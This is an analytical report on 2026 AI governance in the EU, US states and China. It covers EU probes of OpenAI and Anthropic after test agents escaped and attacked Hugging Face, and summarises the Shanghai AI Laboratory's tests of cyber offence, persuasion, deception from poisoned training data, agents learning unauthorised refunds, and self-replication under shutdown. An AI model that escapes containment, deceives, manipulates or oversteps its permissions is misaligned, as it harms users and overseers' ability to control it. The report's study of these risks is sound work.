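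After more news of escaped test agents, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

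On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The replies arrived on 24 November. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations are expected to begin in December but could slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. There is no public sign that it has yet evaluated a model itself or that its questions have changed a release.

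### Whether the duties apply during a test

The investigations may depend on whether the Act applied to the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and the Act does not settle this clearly. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. OpenAI never planned to sell the prototype, so on one reading the Act did not apply to it.

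The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 partly supports this reading because it covers risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during the companies' internal research (Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*).

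Both readings have a weakness. If the exemption covers every test, a developer could avoid the duties for its most dangerous work by keeping the model off the market. If the duties begin only when a model escapes, they cannot require beforehand the precautions that might have contained it, although the threat of a fine could still encourage a developer to take them.

The case may be easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack. The US administration had agreed to its broad launch a few days earlier. If the model was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI could hardly claim that it was still a research model. No court has ruled on any of these arguments.

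### From scientific advice to strategy

The Act also lets outside experts prompt action. In June 2026, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and including Yoshua Bengio. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. Under Article 18 of the Commission's rules for the panel, at least a simple majority of members (31 if all 60 seats are filled) must agree to send an alert.

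After an alert from the panel, the Commission may request information or evaluate the model, and may restrict it if it finds a serious risk. Article 90 uses the word "may", so the Commission does not have to act. The panel does not appear to have issued an alert as of December 2026.

The scientific panel has influenced enforcement less formally. At a special meeting on 9 October, it discussed loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves and the monitoring of models. Members then contributed questions to the information requests for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel's concerns quickly led to official action, though so far only to requests for information.

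It is harder to establish that safety findings shape the EU's wider strategy. The best evidence concerns cyber defence. In July 2026 the Commission adopted the Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. In her remarks on the plan, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, stressed that advanced AI can create cyber exploits in minutes or hours, at a fraction of the cost of human experts. Her remarks suggest that evidence about what models can do influenced the plan. But the plan came before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties, so it does not show that the model reports or the formal requests had any effect.

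The summer's incidents have also become part of EU diplomacy. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels is renewing its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Virkkunen cited the attack on Hugging Face as the kind of international incident likely to recur. At a meeting in November, the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, heard both a review of technological developments and a presentation on a "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe". Neither example shows that an assessment of a particular model changed European policy on research funding, chips or the pace of development.

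The Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information that developers submit. A model report could therefore influence a minister's decision without the public ever learning about it.

### The duties that the EU postponed

The EU began enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models but postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring, education and access to credit. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU governments and the Parliament agreed in May 2026, moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028.

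The European Commission attributed its proposal to "implementation challenges" revealed in consultations in 2025, mainly that technical standards were not ready and that some countries had been slow to appoint the authorities and testing bodies the rules depend on. Bertuzzi's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (2025) reports that Virkkunen had opposed a delay that September but stressed that standards and national authorities had to be in place.

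These reasons concern administrative capacity, not any finding that high-risk systems were safer than expected, so testing a model could not have settled whether to delay. It is reasonable not to penalise companies for failing to meet standards that nobody has written, but people rejected by a faulty hiring system will wait 16 months longer for the protections.

The same package added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared there. Public evidence of harm probably made the ban easier to pass, though that evidence came from people's use of a product already on sale.

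### California, New York and Illinois

Some American states have also turned parts of the companies' voluntary practice into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also generally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for these incident reports.

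Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors can check whether a company follows its published framework, which addresses a weakness of laws that rely on such frameworks. But developers now release several models a year, so an annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than to deciding whether a particular model should go on sale.

The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure and civil penalties. Neither gives a state agency the Commission's power to evaluate a model and order it off the market. But they apply in the country where most of the leading developers work, which makes it easier for officials to reach staff and documents. A federal law could still override them.

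### Cost, evidence and leverage

Developers object that these duties cost money and delay useful products. The 10²⁵ presumption keeps the number of affected companies small, and most of them already ran similar tests before the Act applied. METR has published a free template for the framework that the Code requires. The burden could still spread to smaller European developers, because the threshold is fixed and computing power is getting cheaper. The Commission can amend the threshold, and it should probably do so before testing costs become a large share of what a small company spends on a model.

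A more serious problem is that the AI Office depends on evidence from the companies it supervises. The Future Society, other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. In an interview, Virkkunen conceded that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

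A company's formal reply carries more weight than a voluntary publication because the company can be fined for false or misleading answers. The threat of a fine does not help when the company itself is unaware of an incident. In those cases, the AI Office needs access to logs and people who can interpret them. Before its full powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Until those are in use, the Commission will struggle to dispute a developer's technical claims.

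Europe also has limited leverage over models that companies develop elsewhere. Supporters of the Act reply that a large market can influence products worldwide. At a conference during the UN General Assembly, speakers argued that training a frontier model costs so much that companies will not build a separate version for each jurisdiction and will instead adopt the strictest standard (El Cronista's *UN*). The speakers included Jerry McNerney, the California state senator behind SB 813, a measure on independent verification of AI models.

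This argument is stronger for some duties than for others. A company that improves its tests or the security of its weights for Europe will probably use the same methods everywhere. Safeguards and access are much easier to vary, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that dislikes a European decision could withhold a model from Europe, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos 5.1. European companies would then lose the model's help with cyber defence. Formal investigations may worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

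Taking a model off the European market would not stop its developer from using it internally in California. A fine could still hurt the developer, because the Commission calculates the maximum fine from worldwide turnover.

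## Safety assessment and national planning in China

Under the EU's AI Act, the results of a risk assessment go to a regulator. In China, the government sets goals for AI in national plans that guide ministries and provinces for years at a time, so a risk finding could in principle change those plans as well as a product launch. Detailed test results and plans are public, but very little in the public record connects them.

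### A draft law with one body for strategy and risk

A group of scholars has proposed a closer connection. In March 2024, six academics and an engineer from a state research institute circulated *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Despite its title, it is a proposal with no legal force. Six of its 96 articles matter most here:

| Article | What it proposes | Who gets the result |
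|---|---|---|
| 14 | The state writes AI development plans, and governments from the provincial level up include AI in their economic and social plans | Not applicable |
| 42 | Developers and providers assess security risks before they provide a product, and again after significant changes | The company keeps the report for at least three years |
| 54 | Developers and providers of "critical AI" assess it at least once a year and promptly fix any problems | The AI oversight department |
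| 58 | One national mechanism coordinates both AI strategy and the supervision of AI risks | Not applicable |
| 64 | The state coordinates a national evaluation platform with common tests and standards, which companies can use | Not specified |
| 77 | Developers of AGI carry out regular safety assessments | The AI oversight department |

The assessment in Article 42 covers bias, effects on the public interest, ethics review and whether the protective measures suit the level of risk. The article does not mention weapons or loss of control, though its general reference to "security risks" could include them. Critical AI includes foundation models (large models on which developers build other products) above a level of computing power, size and use that the draft does not specify.

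Article 58 would bring the people who write the national strategy close to the people who supervise risks, but no article obliges the state to revise a plan after an assessment finds a serious danger. Elsewhere, the draft requires regulators to adjust their grading of AI systems as the technology develops (Article 61) and companies to repeat an assessment when a product changes (Article 42), but Article 14 contains no similar requirement for plans. In a serious case, regulators could suspend a company's business or fine it up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its turnover, while the plan that had encouraged the company's work stayed the same.

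How much Article 77 would cover depends on the meaning of the Chinese term 通用人工智能. According to the translator's note, it can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general purpose artificial intelligence". The translator prefers "general AI" because Article 94 defines the term as AI with broad cognitive capabilities and uses in multiple fields, without mentioning human-level ability. The English text nevertheless uses "AGI" in Articles 17 and 77. Under the draft's definition, Article 77 would probably apply to many chatbots already on sale. If the term meant human-level AI, developers could argue that no such system exists yet and that they have nothing to report.

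The draft also exempts scientific research and "free and open-source AI". The second exemption could cover much of China's frontier AI, since many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most models called open source are only open-weight, because their developers do not release the training data and methods. The draft does not define "free and open-source AI", so it is unclear whether open-weight models would be exempt.

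### Tests before a public launch

China has no comprehensive AI law, but it requires some assessments before launch. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company offering a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Companies generally complete the filing before they open a chatbot to the public, so the procedure works much like a permit.

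A 2024 technical document from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, describes the assessment and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", and the others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. The company samples at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer.

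These tests check a model's answers to ordinary questions, not what a determined user could get it to do. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive text, but a single usable answer about making a pathogen could be too many. Passing the refusal test does not rule out such an answer, because a model that refuses a plain question may answer it after a jailbreak.

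TC260's document tells providers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware or biological and chemical weapons. However, it sets no test or passing mark for any of these. The Interim Measures cover only models that companies offer to the public in China, so a research prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack would not require a filing.

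The government has published broader guidance in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from September 2024, as a governance "toolbox" and not a binding law. It was useful mainly as preparation for more detailed rules. The government drafted version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, with research organisations and leading companies, as Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*. This version discusses loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so it covers far more of the catastrophic risks than the filing tests do.

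The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thinks the framework shows how the party-state tries to understand a technology before choosing a policy. TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, two bodies under the CAC, released the framework. TC260 also wrote the filing tests, so it could turn some of the guidance into test requirements. Until it does, a model could do badly on the risks in the framework and still pass the assessment required for launch.

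### The Five-Year Plan and the missing law

The 15th Five-Year Plan sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the plan's 30 mentions of AI, finds that the plan's main aim for AI is to put it to productive use. The plan first calls for self-reliance in chips, computing infrastructure and basic software, and then for AI to raise productivity across industries. The previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research.

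The new plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". According to the newsletter, this is the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body. The draft law's translator had trouble with the same Chinese term, so the phrase may mean AI that is more general but does not necessarily match human ability. The plan supports both general-purpose and industry-specific models, which suggests that Beijing is not relying on a single route.

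The safety provisions are more detailed than in the previous plan, which mentioned safety technology only briefly. They would strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, and manage risk over the full life of an AI system through monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This wording closely follows remarks by President Xi Jinping at a Politburo study session in April 2025. But the only specific risks mentioned in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The plan is more concrete about employment, calling for monitoring of AI's effects and help with retraining and finding work.

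There is good reason to keep a five-year plan general, because a list of dangerous capabilities written in early 2026 could be out of date well before 2030. UK AISI estimated in February that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate held, the time horizon would double almost 13 times during the plan, though the trend may not last that long.

China can change its national plan before then. Under Article 67 of the constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, can approve partial adjustments to the plan between the annual sessions. Governments have also usually reviewed a five-year plan about halfway through, which would be around 2028. Neither procedure requires anyone to consider the results of AI tests.

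Annual documents can change faster. The 2025 report of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's economic planning agency, briefly mentioned integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications. Its 2026 report calls for work on AI legislation and faster construction of a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. Safety is thus on the planners' own agenda, but neither the report nor the newsletter's account of it links the new wording to a test result.

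It is less clear whether China will pass a comprehensive AI law. In March 2026 the minister of justice promised to speed up research and legislation on AI, but the Standing Committee promised in its own report only to strengthen "legislative research", almost the same wording as a year before. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* concludes that a comprehensive law did not look imminent and that China would more likely keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as it did when it revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025.

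### Five risks tested in Shanghai

Some Chinese researchers test for much more than the filing rules require. In February 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published version 1.5 of its risk report (Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). It covers five risks and includes both Chinese and American models:

| Risk | Test | Main result |
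|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Ten models attacked targets in 32 practice environments | The best score was 0.335 out of 1, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Ten models tried to change another model's opinion or vote | They succeeded in 82% to 99% of the opinion tests and 65% to 94% of the votes |
| Strategic deception | Researchers trained four open-weight models on data that contained errors | Dishonesty rose substantially even when only 1% of the data was flawed |
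| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Agents built up memories and tools and used them in later tasks | Most models behaved less safely afterwards |
| Self-replication | An agent had to keep a service running while another process shut it down | Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved its service to safety most often, in 70% of runs |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first version of the report, also covered biological and chemical risks and collusion between agents. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety and governance organisation, ran the biological and chemical tests. Version 1.5 does not update them for newer models.

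In the cyber tests, each model had up to five attempts at each target. The overall score is

Score = 0.2*A* + 0.3*B* + 0.3*C* + 0.2*D*

where *A* is the result on 17 single vulnerable computers, *B* on seven networks of several computers, *C* on five chains in which one break-in must lead to the next, and *D* on three targets behind a current firewall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.59 on single computers but only 0.133 on chains. The models often lost time on harmless computers placed among the vulnerable ones, and none completed the longest attack chain. Liu and colleagues conclude that the threat from advanced autonomous attacks remains low.

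The report's text says that no model got past a firewall, but its results table gives three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, a score of 0.333 for firewalls, which would mean one success in three. If the text is right, Claude's overall score would fall from 0.335 to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's from 0.28 to about 0.21. They would still rank first and second, but whether AI can defeat a working defence matters more to a government than the ranking.

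The laboratory tested models available by the end of January 2026. In April, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack. The two tests differ, and the Shanghai researchers stopped each attempt after at most 150 actions, so the difference in results is not a precise measure of progress. Still, an official who had based a plan on the February report's reassuring conclusion would have needed to reconsider it within two months.

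### What the other four tests measured

The persuasion results are high partly because the target was another language model, and Liu and colleagues describe such models as biased towards compliance. A 99% success rate therefore does not mean that Gemini 3 Pro could change the minds of 99% of people. The proposed remedy, extra training, reduced the average change of opinion by 62% in one small model and 49% in a larger one. It makes those models harder to persuade but does not protect people from persuasive models.

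The deception experiment is more directly useful to developers. The researchers mixed a small amount of wrong medical advice into otherwise clean training data, then tested the models' honesty on unrelated questions. When 1% of the data was flawed, dishonesty rose by about 30% in one Qwen model and 24% in a ByteDance model. Cleaner data helped but did not solve the problem. The researchers deliberately altered the four models they tested, so the figures give little indication of how often models on sale deceive their users.

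Under the heading "uncontrolled AI research and development", Liu and colleagues in Shanghai test whether an agent develops unsafe habits as it learns from its own experience, whereas METR and Anthropic assess how much research a model can do. In one example, agents learned that refunds had earned good ratings and began offering unauthorised ones. After building up such memories, GPT-5.2 acted unsafely in every customer-service case, having done so in none before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted safely in all 40 cases across the four fields tested, though a sample that small is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

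Agents were also careless with software from the internet. In 371 cases, researchers planted malicious code in a repository that the agent might use, and the agents used the repository in 82% to 95% of these cases, depending on the model. A written reminder about security cut this to about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but barely changed it for two of the Chinese models. A regulator could respond to a result like this by, for example, requiring developers to show that their agents inspect outside code, but the result does not help planners estimate how soon AI will automate research.

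The self-replication test was less alarming than it sounds, because the instructions told the agent to keep its service continuously available, and creating a separate copy was the correct solution. A company might well want this behaviour. The agents also copied the service within a computer cluster where they already had permission to act. For a closed model such as Claude, the copy could not include the weights, which Anthropic keeps. More worryingly, some agents launched far more copies than they needed because they did not check whether the first had worked. All 21 model versions in the results date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the test did not cover the newest models.

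Liu and colleagues judge that current risks are "manageable" but call for more rigorous and continuous monitoring. They acknowledge that weak elicitation may have understated what the models could do, and that some areas lack studies with human participants. They do not compare the scores with a fixed limit or recommend withholding any particular model. The findings may have reached Chinese officials through the laboratory's state links, but there seems to be no public evidence that the findings changed a plan or a launch.

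### Measuring a 45-degree line

The laboratory's guiding principle is the "AI-45° Law", a research proposal rather than legislation. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) imagine a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Ideally, both improve at the same rate, so progress follows a 45-degree line. Development may deviate from the line within a defined range, but they argue that capability is already far ahead of safety.

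The graph has two warning lines on the side where capability exceeds safety. Crossing the "red line", for example through autonomous replication, help with weapons, cyberattacks or deception, could bring irreversible catastrophe. Models below the earlier "yellow line" need only basic tests, but developers should apply stricter safeguards to models above it, much as companies do with their capability thresholds.

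But Yang and colleagues give no unit for either axis, and without one the angle has no meaning. For a model that improves on both measures, the angle is

θ = arctan(change in safety / change in capability)

If a new model scores 10 points higher than the old one on a capability test and 5 points higher on a safety test, the angle is about 27 degrees, so safety seems to lag. If the testers report the same safety results on a scale twice as long, the safety gain becomes 10 points and the angle becomes 45 degrees, although the model has not changed.

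A developer could fix the scales in advance, but would still have to decide what counts as safety. In the Shanghai tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most capable attacker and also the only model that never acted unsafely after building up memories. It would rank last if safety meant being unable to attack, and first if safety meant behaving well in the memory experiment. An average of the two would depend on how much weight the testers gave each.

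It is easier to establish whether safety rose or fell than to measure the angle of change, which depends on the scale used. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, tested 22 models on 94 risks, including loss of control and other catastrophic dangers. It found that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 with stronger reasoning was less safe on several measures than the ordinary version.

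Tong and colleagues also rank the highly capable Claude models among the safest, so the result for DeepSeek may reflect how that company trained one version rather than a necessary trade-off between capability and safety. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a paper on a model built under the 45-degree principle, reports that joint training improved both, though this claim comes from the model's own developers.

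Residual risk would probably be a better measure of balance. Suppose a model could cause $10 million in expected harm a year without safeguards, and its safeguards let 10% of that through, leaving a residual risk of $1 million. If the next model could cause $20 million, its safeguards must let through no more than 5% to keep the risk from rising. Balance could then be measured in dollars of expected harm a year, though assessors would still struggle to estimate the figures. Planners could also use this measure to see how much safeguards must improve before the country promotes wider use.

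### Staged release of an open-weight model

Keeping a model's safety in step with its capability is harder once its weights are public, because users can remove its safeguards. In March 2026, Premier Li Qiang praised Chinese open-source models and promised to support open-source communities. China's strategy therefore encourages a kind of release that developers cannot undo if a safety problem is found later.

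Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, propose a framework for deciding how to release model weights, which sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a "green" model with ordinary precautions, but they should restrict or stage the release of a "yellow" model and suspend the release of a "red" one. Assessors should judge the original model together with the versions that skilled users could make from it, so they should retrain the model themselves before release to see what dangerous abilities emerge.

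Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because of its potential for misuse. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then extended access to more users and the API, and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. If Z.AI's account of its own model is accurate, concern about misuse changed the order and timing of a Chinese release, as it did with Mythos Preview, but did not keep the weights private.

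The framework also ties scrutiny to marginal risk, so models well below the closed frontier need only simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. But open-weight models are only months behind in cyber skills, so one could soon match the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, when those abilities no longer look exceptional. The closed models used for comparison would also still have their safeguards. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and want developers to review their thresholds periodically.

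### Competing readings of Beijing's priorities

One interpretation is that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy and control the side effects. The Five-Year Plan supports this, and so does the NDRC minister's projection that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) by 2030. The few risks the plan names are familiar harms to individuals, and the filing tests deal mostly with content. On this view, a finding about catastrophic risk would change the plan only if the risk threatened growth or social stability.

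Others could argue that China's leaders are taking severe risks more seriously. The evidence includes the plan's emergency provisions, version 2.0 of the governance framework, and the 2026 Government Work Report, which was the first to call for better AI governance. The industry minister said that AI must remain under people's control. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an emergency system involving several departments, with regular drills. At the same meetings, the heads of two cybersecurity companies warned of "hacker agents" and of AI escaping human control. Their companies sell protection against such threats, so their warnings are weaker evidence than the official documents.

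A third possibility is that China is racing towards AGI and treats safety as secondary. The plan's reference to AGI and the drive for self-reliance in chips fit this view, but neither is strong evidence. The phrase "exploring pathways" is cautious and sets no date, and a country facing American export controls has reason to want its own chips whatever it intends to build. However, public plans might not reveal a secret programme, and even the scholars' draft leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission.

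The public evidence fits the first interpretation best, but it is compatible with the second because a government can promote AI in factories and also prepare for an emergency. China's agreement in September to an AI dialogue with the United States does not settle the question, since a country might want such talks for safety or for diplomatic advantage.

A clearer sign would be a case in which Chinese officials delayed a model or cut support for a line of research because of a dangerous-capability test. No such case seems to be public, but one could have happened without outsiders knowing. The CAC publishes lists of the services that have completed the filing procedure, but not their assessment reports. If it also published how many services had failed and for what kind of risk, researchers could at least check whether any risk other than content had ever delayed a launch.

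## Risks to society that a test of one model can and cannot show

China's filing rules and most of the Shanghai laboratory's experiments assess one model or service at a time. Some harms to society do not come from any single model, because they depend on how many people use AI, on several systems failing together, or on how schools, employers and governments respond. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers these harms alongside the catastrophic risks that developers test for, and proposes how governments should divide their attention.

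The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. China's premier, Li Qiang, gave the keynote speech when its summit opened in Wuzhen on 3 November, according to Global Times' *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026). Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who also chairs the EU's scientific panel. Contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent as well as academics and civil society groups from several continents. The report leaves out military AI, and its conclusions do not represent the position of any contributor or country.

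### Five areas of risk

The report sorts risks by whom or what they affect:

| Risk area | Example | Rating in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Criminals use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials | Strong evidence; substantial harm, with incidents rising fast |
| Information integrity | A deepfake video falsely claims that an Irish presidential candidate has withdrawn | Substantial harm, with a growing reach |
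| Critical systems | Many banks depend on the same few AI suppliers | Increasing harm; potentially significant effects |
| Social cognition and structure | Young people find fewer jobs, or students learn less | Limited harm so far, but it builds up |
| Catastrophic and existential | People lose control of a highly autonomous system | Little real-world exposure; potentially severe consequences |

The ratings are qualitative and draw on model evaluations, incident records and expert judgement, each of which has gaps. For incidents, the World Internet Conference relies on an OECD database of media reports, which has about 2,700 entries for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The increase may reflect more incidents or only more press interest, and slow harms rarely produce a news story.

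A test of one model is most useful for the first and last areas, because it can show whether the model writes working malware or escapes from a sandbox. It is much less useful for the other three. Suppose ten banks each use a different model, and each model fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all ten banks will practically never fail on the same day. If all ten use the same model, they fail together on one day in 100. A reliability test would find the same 1% failure rate in both cases, because the danger comes from the banks all choosing the same supplier.

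### Which risks to assess before release

The report sets priorities by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency is higher when harm is already frequent, spreads quickly or leaves little time to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Together they give four responses:

- urgent but localised harm, such as a wave of similar frauds: contain it quickly
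- widespread harm that builds up slowly: monitor it over the long term and adjust how people use AI
- urgent harm that is widespread and hard to reverse: evaluate models before deployment
- harm that is neither urgent nor widespread: manage it routinely and review it from time to time

For the third group, the World Internet Conference calls for dangerous-capability evaluations and red teaming before deployment, with capability thresholds fixed in advance. It also calls for operators to remain able to take over from the system, reduce its functions, roll it back or shut it down. A catastrophic risk can count as urgent under this scheme even if it has never happened, because there may be very little time to stop it once it starts.

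This is a sensible way to ration testing capacity, but the report states the rule inconsistently. Its summary applies the rule to all widespread, hard-to-reverse harms, whereas its detailed chapter adds that they must be urgent. The difference matters for harms that develop slowly but are hard to undo. For example, if firms stop training beginners for ten years, they will lack experienced staff and be unable to produce them quickly. Under the summary's version of the rule, this risk would be evaluated before release, when a test would find nothing. Under the chapter's version, it would be left to monitoring, which might detect it late. The report also sets no numerical cut-offs, so two governments could put the same risk in different groups.

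### How prepared 24 countries are

The report also reviews how ready 24 countries are to manage these risks. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to grade each country on 22 indicators in six dimensions, and they treat the top two of the five grades as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

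| Dimension | Share of grades in the top two | Weakest indicator (countries in the top two grades) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to carry out policy (7) |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders (7) |
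| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Reducing risk and controlling deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Governing data, supply chains and open-source AI (5) |

Countries have found it easier to write standards, where 16 reach the top two grades, than to control or trace what AI systems do. The 13 high-income countries score best overall. The eight upper-middle-income countries score about the same as the poorest group, but that group has only three countries, so a change in one country's grade moves the group's share on an indicator by 33 percentage points.

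Some countries may score low more because they have not needed to act than because they are unprepared. A country can reach the top two grades for controlling deployment only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country with strong powers that it has not yet needed therefore scores below one that has used weaker powers once. However, the rule avoids rewarding laws that exist only on paper.

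The larger limit is that the researchers counted only public evidence. They warn that a country may have arrangements they found no evidence of. The American testing framework under Executive Order 14409 is finished but unpublished, and China does not publish the assessment reports that companies file. A review of this kind cannot show whether a secret system is good or bad. This review also stops at 31 August 2026, before the White House told AI companies in October to report security incidents. The World Internet Conference gives no country an overall score or rank, which seems right for evidence this uneven.

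### A scientific report without recommendations

Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, and more than 100 independent experts contributed to it. A panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised the experts, who had full discretion over the content, so no government could remove a finding.

Where experts disagree, the report sets out the competing views. On employment, some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The report also describes several plausible paths for the future pace of AI progress, without choosing one.

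The report informs policymakers but does not recommend policies. Evidence can show that a safeguard reduces a risk and what its downsides are, but whether the reduction justifies those downsides depends on values, which differ between governments. Recommending policies would probably also have made it harder to keep so many countries involved. However, a minister who has to decide with little evidence gets a good description of the problem without advice on what to do.

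The World Internet Conference recommends measures including joint evaluations, shared formats for incident reports and cross-border emergency exercises. Most of this advice is general enough for almost any government to accept. The two reports are most useful together, with the scientific one as a guide to what is known and the other as a checklist of what a country may lack.

### Persuasion, a social risk that a test can measure

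Some risks to society show up in a test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The study, supported by UK AISI, measured the effect on people, whereas the Shanghai laboratory used another language model as the target.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human whose task was to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI model or a human. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

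Compared with the control group, ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. AI moved them 8.2 points more than the workers did and 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. After about eight more hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the same AI, they were still 4.1 points behind it.

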